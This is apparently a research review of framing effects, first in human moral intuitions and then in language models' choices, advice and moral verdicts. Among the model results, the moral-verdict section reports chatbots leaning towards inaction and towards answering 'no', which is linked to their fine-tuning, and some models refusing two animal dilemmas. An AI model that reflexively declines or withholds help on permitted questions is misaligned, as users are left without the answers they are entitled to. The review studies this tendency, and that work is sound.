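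Researchers can find the actual share only by showing both wordings to the same person. McDonald and colleagues found only 19 articles that did this, against 86 that showed each person one wording. The average d in the 19 was 0.67, which can't be compared directly with the 0.50, because a d from repeated answers is calculated using the standard deviation of people's changes rather than of the answers themselves. If people's answers to the two wordings have a correlation of 0.7, for example, a d of 0.67 corresponds to about 0.52 on the scale used for the 0.50.

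*Moral Framing Effects Within Subjects*, a 2021 paper by Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, examines framing within individuals. McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, cite it on the open question of whether wording affects most people slightly or a minority strongly. Showing the same person both versions can hide some of the effect, because a participant who recognises the second version may repeat his first answer to appear consistent. An undecided participant may also answer differently the second time even if the wording stays the same, and an experiment would need to repeat some questions unchanged to measure that.

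### Framing and the reliability of moral intuitions

Philosophers disagree about what these effects mean for moral knowledge. According to moral intuitionism, people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that framing effects undermine this view. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument in five steps, which amount to the following:

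1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, they need independent support for those intuitions.
2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. They therefore need independent support for their moral intuitions in those circumstances.

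Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step for the sake of argument but thinks the second is too strong. Eyesight sometimes misleads people, yet they are still justified in believing most of what they see. In her view, justification depends on how likely the framing is to determine the judgment, which she estimates from the difference between groups. In a study by Haidt and Baron, a man lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. Of the participants who first read a version in which the buyer was a stranger, 88 percent judged the lie worse if told to a friend, compared with 66 percent of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton concludes from this 22-point difference that 78 percent of people would have made the same judgment in either order.

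Demaree-Cotton applied this method to the published studies of moral judgment she could find. On average, in the cases with a significant framing effect, 80 percent of people would have given the same verdict under either framing. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief isn't justified if the chance of error is as high as 45 percent. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80 percent is probably good enough for a belief to be justified until someone finds a reason against it, though she admits her intuition about this is not very strong.

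Most of the effects in Demaree-Cotton's table come from the order of the cases, a few come from changing the agent from a named man to "you", and none come from gain and loss wording. She left out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's dilemmas because they asked participants to choose, not to judge whether the act was morally right. The meta-analysis fills this gap. By her method, its average of 0.50 means that about 78 percent of people would answer the same way under both wordings, and its corrected average means that about 90 percent would. On her measure, the meta-analysis's average agrees with hers almost exactly, though McDonald and colleagues say their evidence makes moral intuitions less reliable than she suggests.

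The disease problem is harder to reconcile with Demaree-Cotton's view. Among Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers, the 47-point gap means that 53 percent would answer the same way under both wordings, which is below even the 55 percent that Sinnott-Armstrong considers inadequate. Demaree-Cotton would reply that favoring a program isn't a moral judgment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think it is, because the participants are deciding what to do when other people's lives are at stake.

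McDonald and colleagues have a better objection to her method. As populations A and B illustrate, a difference between groups is not the probability that wording decides a randomly chosen person's verdict. Her calculation assumes that nobody switches in the unexpected direction. If some people do, fewer than 80 percent would have given the same verdict under either wording.

Demaree-Cotton's method also overstates the error that framing is known to cause. When a person's verdict depends on the wording, one of the two verdicts may still be correct. If both wordings are equally common, he is then wrong half the time, so a 22-point gap guarantees an error rate of at least 11 percent. To guarantee Sinnott-Armstrong's error rate of 45 percent, framing would have to change the verdicts of 90 percent of people. This helps Demaree-Cotton's case, but a small framing effect is not evidence that people's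 intuitions are accurate, because those who give the same answer under both wordings may be wrong both times.

Demaree-Cotton also argues that experiments pick cases in which framing is likely to matter. They use strange dilemmas with no obvious answer, whereas research outside ethics has found weaker effects on strongly held attitudes. Nobody expects a change of wording to make torturing a child seem acceptable. She cites findings that the order of the cases doesn't affect judgments about pushing a man in front of the trolley. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger sample did show a small effect there. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for pushing was 5.5 when the case came first and 5.2 when it came second. Ratings of pulling the lever, which people find less clear, moved much more, from 3.2 to 4.2. Her general point still holds, although calling judgments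 about pushing "immune" to order was too strong.

Real situations may expose people to several framing effects at once. If three independent effects each had a 20 percent chance of deciding a verdict, there would be a 49 percent chance that at least one of them did. Demaree-Cotton replies that nobody knows whether such effects are independent. They might cancel out, or the same people might be susceptible to all of them.

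The amount of unreliability we can accept also depends on the consequences of a mistake. McDonald and colleagues argue that a small framing effect may be tolerable in a hypothetical dilemma but not in a jury's verdict or a decision that could break up a family. This is a good reason to check intuitions before acting on them when a lot is at stake, but it doesn't show that moral intuitions in general are unjustified. Telling people to reflect made no difference in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, so the check would have to be more specific. For example, a juror could restate the evidence in the opposite terms and see whether she reaches the same verdict.

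## Gain and loss wording in language models' choices and advice

A language model can answer both wordings of a problem without remembering its first answer, which a juror who restates the evidence in the opposite terms cannot do. In an early result from 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, showed a framing effect on short scenarios from psychology. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) mention this result as background in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, and tested much later systems on problems based on the disease problem.

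### Framing gaps in six conversational models

Chandramouli and Gernand wrote four scenarios: 600 people face an outbreak, a $600,000 reserve fund is at risk, a storm threatens 600 units of city equipment, and a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest. The safe option saves one third of what is at risk for certain, and the gamble saves everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success is 1 in 3 for the people and the equipment, and somewhere between 10 and 50 percent for the fund and the forest.

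Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version. For example, "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain". Six conversational models from 2024 and 2025 made 11,519 choices in all. Conversational models answer directly instead of working through a problem first. One of the six, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can reason before it answers, but Chandramouli and Gernand switched that off.

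In some runs the model read only the scenario, and in others it could open two, three or four cards with more information before choosing. The table gives the percentage of safe choices without cards, followed by the framing gap in percentage points for each number of cards. The percentages come from 120 runs per wording, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Safe, gain wording | Safe, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
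|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models shifted in the same direction as people do, and the smallest gap, 27 points, is slightly larger than the 24 points that DeKay found in US adults. This doesn't mean the models are more sensitive to wording than people, because the two options are nearly equal in value, and a model that answers decisively can switch from one to the other after a slight change in its leaning. The same change would alter the choices of only some people in a group, since they start from different leanings.

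The size of the gap also depends on the exact wording. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each of four versions, keeping the numbers and the frame. Across the three wordings, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A gap measured with one pair of sentences may therefore differ greatly from the gap measured with another.

### Reading more before choosing

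The cards tested whether a model's choice depends less on how the outcomes are worded when the model has more facts. Each scenario had seven cards, titled Cost, Benefits, Timing, Reliability, Worst case, Side effects and Who is affected. Each card gave one line about the safe option and one about the gamble. The model saw the titles, picked which cards to read, and then chose between the two options after reading them. It nearly always picked as many cards as it could.

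Every model's gap was smaller with two cards than with none. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance that a gap of less than 10 points would matter little in practice, and they required the whole 95 percent confidence interval to lie within that limit. Of the 18 results with cards, only GPT-4.1's with four cards and Qwen3's with two met this standard. More cards didn't always narrow the gap. GPT-4o-mini's gap grew from 36 points with two cards to 66 with four, which was larger than its gap with none.

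But Chandramouli and Gernand point out that the cards are not neutral. In the outbreak scenario, the safe program starts immediately and has mild, well-documented side effects. The gamble takes about two weeks to work, and nobody knows what side effects it would have in all 600 people. Only the Benefits card gives a reason to gamble. The models mostly opened the Worst case and Reliability cards, which describe how the gamble can fail.

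Reasons to play safe will narrow the gap between gain and loss wording even if a model remains just as sensitive to wording. Without cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time under gain wording, so adding cards couldn't raise that rate. Under loss wording, four cards raised the rate from 38 to 96 percent, which cut the gap from 62 points to 4. This ceiling affects odds less. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap fell from 27 points to 7, but in a regression covering all versions of the scenarios, loss wording divided its odds of choosing the safe option by about eight, whether it had no cards or four.

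The cards might also help as complete descriptions do, by giving the part of the outcome that the scenario leaves out. A model that reads "400 people will die" can learn from the Benefits card that 200 will be saved. This can't explain most of the drop in GPT-4.1, because it opened that card in only 12 percent of its two-card runs, and by then its gap had already fallen to 11 points. Some of the drop may come from the change of format, since models answered one message without cards and two with them. A better test would keep the format fixed and use cards that favour neither option.

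Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students at Penn State. Students who opened no cards or one chose the safe option in 69 percent of gain-worded decisions and 49 percent of loss-worded ones. Among decisions made after two or three cards, the gap was −4 points, and after four cards it was 6. It looks as though reading made the effect disappear, but the design can't support that conclusion:

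- Every student saw the outbreak and the fund in gain wording, and then the storm and the wildfire in loss wording. Any difference between the wordings could come from the topics or their order.
- Students chose how many cards to open. They opened none or one in 28 percent of the gain-worded decisions and 54 percent of the loss-worded ones, which came last, so the decisions with few cards may be those of people who were getting tired.

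The students also read each card before deciding whether to open another, whereas the models had to name all their cards in advance. The two sets of gaps therefore do not measure whether people or models benefit more from information.

### Lives, money and military crises

Human studies don't settle whether framing effects are stronger for lives than for money. Chandramouli and Gernand's counts allow this comparison for models, but only in runs with cards. The next table gives each model's framing gap by topic, calculated from those counts, with about 90 runs per wording.

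| Model | People | Equipment | Reserve fund | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16 | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49 | 47 | 12 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 40 | 79 | 42 |

Five of the six models show a larger gap for people than for the fund. However, the two scenarios differ in more than what is at stake. The outbreak scenario gives an exact 1-in-3 chance of success, while the fund scenario gives a range, and the fund's Worst case card describes losing everything as likely. That alone could lead a model to choose the safe option for the fund under both wordings.

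The equipment scenario is a better comparison because it gives the same exact chance as the outbreak scenario. The gap between gain and loss wording is much larger for lives than for equipment in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, somewhat larger in Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, and about the same in the other two models. Even the clear differences may have little to do with the value of a life, because only the outbreak scenario uses the word "die", and only it resembles a famous problem that the models may have seen in training.

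Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, compared civilian scenarios with geopolitical ones, most of which were military. He tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its reasoning mode, counting the two Claude modes as separate models for a total of five. Each model answered each version of a scenario 25 times, choosing among three options with the same average payoff: half a point for certain, a 50 percent chance of one point, or a 25 percent chance of two. Payne scored these options 0, 1 and 2 for risk and subtracted the average score under the gain version from the average under the loss version. A positive result means more risk-taking in the loss version, and the maximum is 2.

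| Scenario | Type | Average of the five models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | Civilian | +1.67 | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Business merger | Civilian | −0.03 | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Career change | Civilian | −0.51 | −0.60 to −0.37 |
| Border dispute | Geopolitical | +0.43 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | Geopolitical | +0.32 | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | Geopolitical | +0.19 | −0.16 to +0.45 |
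| Trade route | Geopolitical | −0.04 | −0.36 to +0.08 |

In Payne's figures, the average framing effect is larger in the civilian scenarios (+0.38) than in the military ones (+0.22), although Payne writes in his abstract that the effects are far larger in military scenarios. The largest effect by a wide margin is in the championship game, a civilian scenario. The military results are more consistent, because every model took more risk in the loss version of both the maritime crisis and the English border dispute.

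The two versions of the championship scenario describe different situations, so the result isn't a framing effect in the usual sense. The game is tied with two minutes left in the gain version, while the team is 15 points behind in the loss version. A coach who plays cautiously when tied and attacks when about to lose is responding to the score. The career scenario has the same problem in the opposite direction. All five models became more cautious in its loss version, but that version describes an industry with widespread layoffs, which is a good reason to take the guaranteed job.

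The border dispute comes closer to testing wording alone. In both versions, a rival state has moved forces into a disputed region, and the options are almost the same. The models chose the safe option, negotiation, in 68 percent of gain runs and 25 percent of loss runs, a framing gap of 42 points. Still, only the loss version describes the territory as "rightfully" belonging to the model's side. As in the fairness surveys, people and models may judge a loss differently when the loser has a claim to what he could lose.

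### Advice on high-stakes decisions

People who ask a chatbot for advice often describe one course of action that may or may not work. They rarely ask it to choose between a sure option and a gamble with the same average outcome. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's advice changes when the user gives the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. Describing the same option by its good side or its bad side is called valence framing.

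The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and consumer rights, each with a decision such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. The chance of success was 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent. A gain version might give "80% chance of success" and the matching loss version "20% chance of not succeeding". Seven models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini (released in 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), answered yes, no or uncertain, and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

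The models changed their recommendation between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 matched sets, or 32.4 percent. GPT-4o-mini changed most often, in 63 percent of sets, and Qwen3-VL-235B least often, in 22 percent. In 98 percent of the changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". The recommendation switched between yes and no in 0.6 percent of sets.

When an answer changed between gain and loss wording, the answer to loss wording was usually closer to no. The model went from uncertain to no in 1,301 sets and from yes to uncertain in another 681, which together make up 92 percent of all the changes. Loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20 percent and by 0.11 when it was 80 percent. Human raters who didn't know which wording the model had read also judged the answers to loss wording to be more focused on risk and more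 directive.

Some of these changes could be chance, because even at temperature zero a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. To estimate how many, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and gave each version to three of the models three times. Answers to the same wording differed in 7.1 percent of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss wordings differed in 34.3 percent.

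Repeating a prompt shows how much the answers vary when the text stays the same, but not how much they would vary if the prompt were reworded within the same frame, so some of the 34 percent may reflect a general sensitivity to wording. That sensitivity should push the advice in both directions about equally, though, and these changes were heavily one-sided.

The results don't show loss aversion. "Not succeeding" may make a missed benefit seem like a loss, in which case the coefficient λ could play a part, but simply mentioning failure could also make a plan look worse. The change isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Sher and McKenzie's work suggests that someone who mentions the chance of failure may already have doubts about the plan, and a human adviser might reasonably take those doubts into account. However, most users would probably want the same advice for the same odds, whether they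 mentioned the chance of success or the chance of failure.

### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues removed most of the difference by giving the model the probabilities of both success and failure in a standard form, which they call probability canonicalization. Whether a user writes that a treatment has a 60 percent chance of working or a 40 percent chance of not working, the prompt gives the model both figures, 60 percent for success and 40 percent for failure.

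With both probabilities stated, the recommendation changed in 6.7 percent of matched comparisons, down from 34.2 percent. Repeating an identical conversational prompt changed the recommendation about as often. The average difference in rated risk also fell, from 0.36 points to almost zero.

Zhang and colleagues also told the model to identify both probabilities itself and base its advice on them. The recommendation still changed in 22.8 percent of comparisons, about two thirds of the original rate. Any of these models can easily work out that a 40 percent chance of failure means a 60 percent chance of success, so the instruction probably fails for some other reason. The one-sided description may still influence the advice even after the model has identified the other side.

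The remedy works by making the two prompts more alike, so a developer can apply it only where the missing half of the description follows from the half the user gave, as with the probability of a single event. Advice that doesn't change with the wording can still be bad. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the recommendations were right, and most of their scenarios leave out the user's preferences, which an adviser would need to know.

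Stating both sides reduced framing effects more in these models than complete descriptions did in DeKay's participants. This may be because DeKay's descriptions kept their gain or loss words, while Zhang and colleagues put the probabilities in a common form.

### Do reasoning models resist framing?

Ge and colleagues concluded that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, are insensitive to framing. They based this on the same choices they used to fit prospect theory. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like an agent that always picks the higher average payoff. The conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, did not, and Ge and colleagues report that the gain or loss frame strongly affected them.

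Their loss frame is not a rewording, however. It turns a sure gain of $3,500 into a sure loss of $3,500, so the experiment concerns the reflection effect instead of framing. Ge and colleagues measure consistency between the two versions as:

- frame consistency = 1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p is the share of runs in which the respondent chose a particular option, such as the gamble. The formula gives a perfect score to a respondent who gambles in one version exactly as often as he declines to gamble in the other. Consider a choice between a sure $3,500 and an 80 percent chance of $5,000, and the same choice with losses:

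| Respondent | Gambles with gains | Gambles with losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Shows a full reflection effect | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A group that splits evenly both times | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The measure gives a perfect score both to an ideal calculator and to someone who behaves just as prospect theory predicts. It gives the lowest score, zero, to a person who always prefers certainty, even though that preference is consistent. A respondent who always picked the first option listed would also score zero if the order stayed the same. Ge and colleagues found that order strongly influenced the conversational models, so it may explain some of their apparent sensitivity to the frame.

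This may also explain why people were far less affected by the frame than the conversational models were, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. They pooled the participants' answers, so a group that divides fairly evenly will score well however its individual members answer. A person with a strong reflection effect would also score well.

The experiment is evidence that reasoning models usually find the option with the better average payoff, for losses as well as gains. We can infer little from this about the disease problem, where the averages are equal and calculating them doesn't settle the choice. Chandramouli and Gernand's equal-average scenarios would be a good test, but they didn't test any reasoning models on them.

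Other evidence suggests that reasoning does not reliably prevent framing effects. Payne found no systematic difference between the reasoning and non-reasoning models in his scenarios. OpenAI's o3 worked out the expected values in about 85 percent of its military decisions and still took more risk in the loss versions. In one explanation, it wrote that all three options had the same expected value, then chose the riskier response because it would signal resolve. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can both reason before they answer, changed their advice in about 33 percent of matched sets. With the conversational prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice less often, in 14 percent of sets. Ge and colleagues also describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as insensitive to the frame.

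Payne argues that the bias comes from the language of a scenario, because it disappeared when he replaced the stories with mathematical notation. Given the notation, GPT-4o answered that the options were equivalent in 98 percent of runs, and o3 did so in 100 percent. When he made them choose, both models chose the certain option every time, whether the problem was about achieving a gain or preventing a loss.

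In this condition, though, o3's quoted answers are based on a linear value function, meaning that each point counts the same. If the problem specified such a function, indifference was the only correct answer, and the result shows that the models can follow a formula. When forced to choose, o3 called the certain option a natural way to break the tie. A model with a fixed rule for ties will choose the same way under both frames, so its consistency tells us little about how it would handle a decision described in words.

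### When the choice hides the effect

An experiment that counts only choices can also miss a framing effect. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe designed for quick decisions inside other software. Jev gives a probability for each option on a list and returns the most probable one, but doesn't write text. The researchers used version 1.13.0 in the autumn of 2026 and collected 2,000 responses on framing, half to an original problem and half to an edited version.

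On the original problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 500 responses to the gain wording and in 97 percent of the 500 responses to the loss wording. The framing gap was 3 percentage points, compared with 50 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. But Jev gave the gamble a probability 34 points higher under the loss wording.

Jev's confidence scores show what these probabilities were. With two options, confidence is twice the higher probability, minus one. Under gain wording, confidence was about 90 percent, so Jev gave the certain option a probability of about 95 percent. Under loss wording, confidence fell to between 16 and 25 percent, which puts the certain option at about 60 percent. The certain option was still the more probable one, so Jev still chose it. This pattern, in which the wording changes the probabilities but not the choice, is saturation.

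The framing gap therefore depends heavily on how a system turns its probabilities into an answer. If Jev picked its answers at random in proportion to its probabilities, as chatbots usually do, the figures above would produce a gap of about 34 points, well within the range that Chandramouli and Gernand found in chatbots. Software that uses Jev's probabilities could also behave differently under the two wordings. For example, a program that acts automatically when the probability is above 80 percent and otherwise asks a person would act on the gain version but ask a person about the loss version.

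On the edited problem, however, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, and loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points on average instead of raising it.

### Have models memorised the disease problem?

Many articles and textbooks describe the disease problem and its results, and models were probably trained on many of these descriptions. The effect on their answers is hard to predict. A model might reproduce the answers people usually give and show a large framing gap, or it might apply the lesson usually drawn from the problem, that the two versions are equivalent, and show no gap.

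Jev's results fit the idea that familiarity matters, because loss wording pushed its probabilities in the usual human direction only on the original problem. Imperatrice and colleagues found a sharper contrast on another famous question, which asks whether a woman is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The first must be at least as likely. Jev got this right in all 500 responses to the original and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version. Imperatrice and colleagues say this doesn't establish that the model had memorised the original. They tested the framing problem with only one edited version, and some other change in the text could have reversed the effect.

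The disease problem also stood out in Chandramouli and Gernand's study, where the version worded as deaths accounted for almost all of the framing gap that remained when GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards. The models chose the safe option in 73 and 66 percent of those runs, but in at least 96 percent of the runs for every other scenario. They may have recognised the problem, or they may have reacted to the statement that 400 people will die. An experiment could separate these explanations by describing deaths in an unfamiliar situation with different numbers.

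Recognition of the disease problem can't explain all of the framing effect in that study. Without cards, every model had a gap of at least 23 points even when the loss-worded scenarios were about the storm and the wildfire. The gap remained when the topics were swapped, so it didn't depend on which topics had the loss wording. However, the new scenarios keep the original's structure, with 600 units at risk and a sure option that saves a third of them, and a model might have learned that pattern from the many published variants.

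Payne wrote new scenarios with three options to avoid this problem. He argues that a model repeating the research literature would gamble more in every loss version, but his models became more cautious in the career scenario. This is a fair argument against simple repetition, but the changed facts in his scenarios make it hard to say how much of the remaining effect, if any, is due to framing.

The best evidence that framing affects models' answers beyond memorised problems comes from Zhang and colleagues. Their 240 scenarios don't copy the disease problem or offer a choice between a sure option and a gamble, but loss wording made the advice more negative in all kinds of decisions. Models may have picked up this tendency from the way people write about success and failure, as Payne suggests, without memorising any particular experiment. Memorisation could still change the size or direction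 of the effect in the disease problem, so whether a model's answers there show a large gap or none, they are weak evidence of how it will respond to gains and losses in a new decision.

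## Moral verdicts and the form of the question

People also ask chatbots for moral verdicts, such as whether an act is acceptable or whether they should do it. The answer is often yes or no. A model can be biased towards "no", or towards leaving things as they are, regardless of how it weighs the gains and losses. Researchers have to measure these biases before they can attribute a verdict to loss aversion.

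### A preference for inaction and a preference for "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought.

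In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people did. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act.

In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but this depended on whether altruism required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before, for example by staying in a hated job that helps a lot of people. Preferences for altruism and inaction would produce the models' figures if they cancelled out when altruism required action and reinforced each other when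 it didn't.

Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem, and you can either leave the call to help or stay on it. Someone who prefers inaction will answer no to "Do you leave?" and yes to "Do you stay?" A model that answers no to both contradicts itself. Cheung and colleagues found this bias in two experiments. The first compared the models with 474 people, and the second compared them with 491 people on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. According to 404 Media, reversing the question in the Reddit dilemmas shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

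Both biases may come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Dolan describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1 in which the chatbot showed both biases. The version trained only to predict text showed neither, and neither did Centaur, which researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence about Llama, though other companies tune their models differently. Companies often tune chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and a rater who sees one answer at a time can't tell that the model would give a contradictory answer to the reversed question.

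### Inaction and loss aversion

A preference for inaction can look like loss aversion. If a model measures gains and losses from the present state of affairs, an act that helps some people and harms others brings both a gain and a loss, so a loss-averse model will often refuse to act. Loss aversion could also explain the figures on altruism, because quitting the job takes help away from people who now have it. According to *CogBias* (2026), Kahneman and colleagues linked the preference for the status quo to loss aversion in 1991, and Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron separated that preference from omission bias experimentally in 1992.

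The two explanations make different predictions when more lives are at stake. Suppose an act kills one person and saves two. A model with a λ of 2.25 and a linear value function refuses, since the loss counts for 2.25 and the gain for 2. A model with a λ of 1 and a fixed penalty for acting equal to 1.5 deaths also refuses, since the total against acting is 2.5. If the act kills 100 people and saves 200, the loss-averse model still refuses (225 against 200), but the model with the fixed penalty acts (101.5 against 200).

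Loss aversion and a bias against acting also lead to different choices when every outcome counts as a loss. Suppose one person dies if the model acts and two die if it doesn't. λ multiplies the deaths on both sides and cancels, as it does in the disease problem, so a loss-averse model acts. A model with the same bias against acting still doesn't act, because one death plus the penalty of 1.5 for acting is worse than two deaths.

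We can also test for a preference for inaction by changing what happens if the decision-maker does nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this in 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to euthanize it. In one scenario the friend waits for the driver's word, and in the other the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. The table shows the answers we should expect from different respondents, assuming that the loss-averse ones value the deer's life and its relief from suffering about equally.

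| Respondent | "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" | "Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer?" |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks euthanasia is best | Yes | No |
| Thinks the deer should live | No | Yes |
| Prefers not to act | No | No |
| Loss averse, counting from the present, when the deer is alive | No | Yes |
| Loss averse, counting from what will happen if nobody acts | No | No |

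Answering no to both questions is therefore evidence of a preference for inaction rather than for either outcome. It rules out loss aversion only if we know that the model measures gains and losses from the present situation. If the model instead uses the planned euthanasia as its reference point, stopping the friend counts as a loss of the deer's relief, so loss aversion also favors doing nothing.

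Lee and colleagues tested eight models. The share of pairs in which a model answered no to both questions ranged from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for Gemma-3-12B. When two models came from the same family, the larger one always did this less often. For example, the rate was 49 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 11 percent for the 70-billion-parameter one.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary set of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which a model reached opposite conclusions when told to follow different ethical theories. The average rate across the eight models was about 30 percent on the selected scenarios and 17 percent on a random sample of all the scenarios the researchers had written.

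A more basic problem with the test is that "no" always means inaction. A model that answered "no" to every question would appear to have the strongest possible omission bias, and Cheung and colleagues had already found that many models lean towards "no". Gemini 2.0 Flash shows the opposite pattern. It answered "yes" to both questions in 23 percent of pairs, which could likewise come from a bias towards acting or towards the word "yes".

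### Separating the word from its position

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses a set of questions designed to separate these pulls. The study drew on 20 established dilemmas about subjects such as sacrificing one person for others, redistribution and assisted dying. In each dilemma, one course of action harms someone or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The main part of the study included 1.35 million trials, each in a fresh conversation. The comparisons use only 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer two about animals.

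The story of each dilemma stays the same throughout, and only the question changes. A model that answers yes to "Do you approve?" should answer no to "Do you oppose?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the greater-good course when support takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when support takes a "no". Then:

- stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1
- pull towards "yes": b = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model answers yes to "Do you approve?" 60 percent of the time and no to "Do you oppose?" 90 percent of the time. Its stance is 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5, on a scale from −1 (always against the course) to 1 (always for it). It supports the course 75 percent of the time on average across the two questions. Its pull is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, which is towards "no". A model with the same stance and no pull would support the course 75 percent of the time on either question.

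Because both probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, the absolute values of z and b can't add up to more than 1. A large pull (b) therefore limits the size of the stance (z). If b is −0.9, z must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever verdict the model would give on the dilemma in another format.

However, b could come from the word "no" or from its place on the page. If the prompt always prints "yes" before "no", a model that prefers the last option will also seem to prefer "no". Huang therefore ran every question in both orders. Write b₁ for the pull when "yes" comes first and b₂ for the pull when "no" does:

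- pull from the word = (b₁ + b₂) / 2
- pull from the position = (b₁ − b₂) / 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias (b₁) of any configuration, at −0.91. When "yes" came first, it said no to both questions almost every time, so its answers contained very little information about the dilemmas. The bias combines a pull of −0.70 towards the word "no" with a pull of −0.21 towards the option printed last. When "no" came first, the two pulls worked against each other, which implies a b₂ of −0.49. The b₁ figure is less certain than most in the study because Huang could not use all of this configuration's planned answers.

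### A pull towards the affirmative verdict

Crossing the questions with print order doesn't show whether a model that leans towards "yes" is drawn to the word itself or to affirming whatever the question puts forward. Huang separated the two by replacing "yes" and "no" with A and B, with A standing for the affirmative answer in half of the versions and the negative answer in the other half. He combined this with both questions and both print orders, making eight versions across which any pull towards a letter or a position cancels out.

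Huang calls the pull that remains, apart from the stance, verdict attachment. A model with positive verdict attachment is more inclined to approve when asked whether it approves, and to oppose when asked whether it opposes.

| Configuration | Apparent bias | From the word | From the position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
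| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

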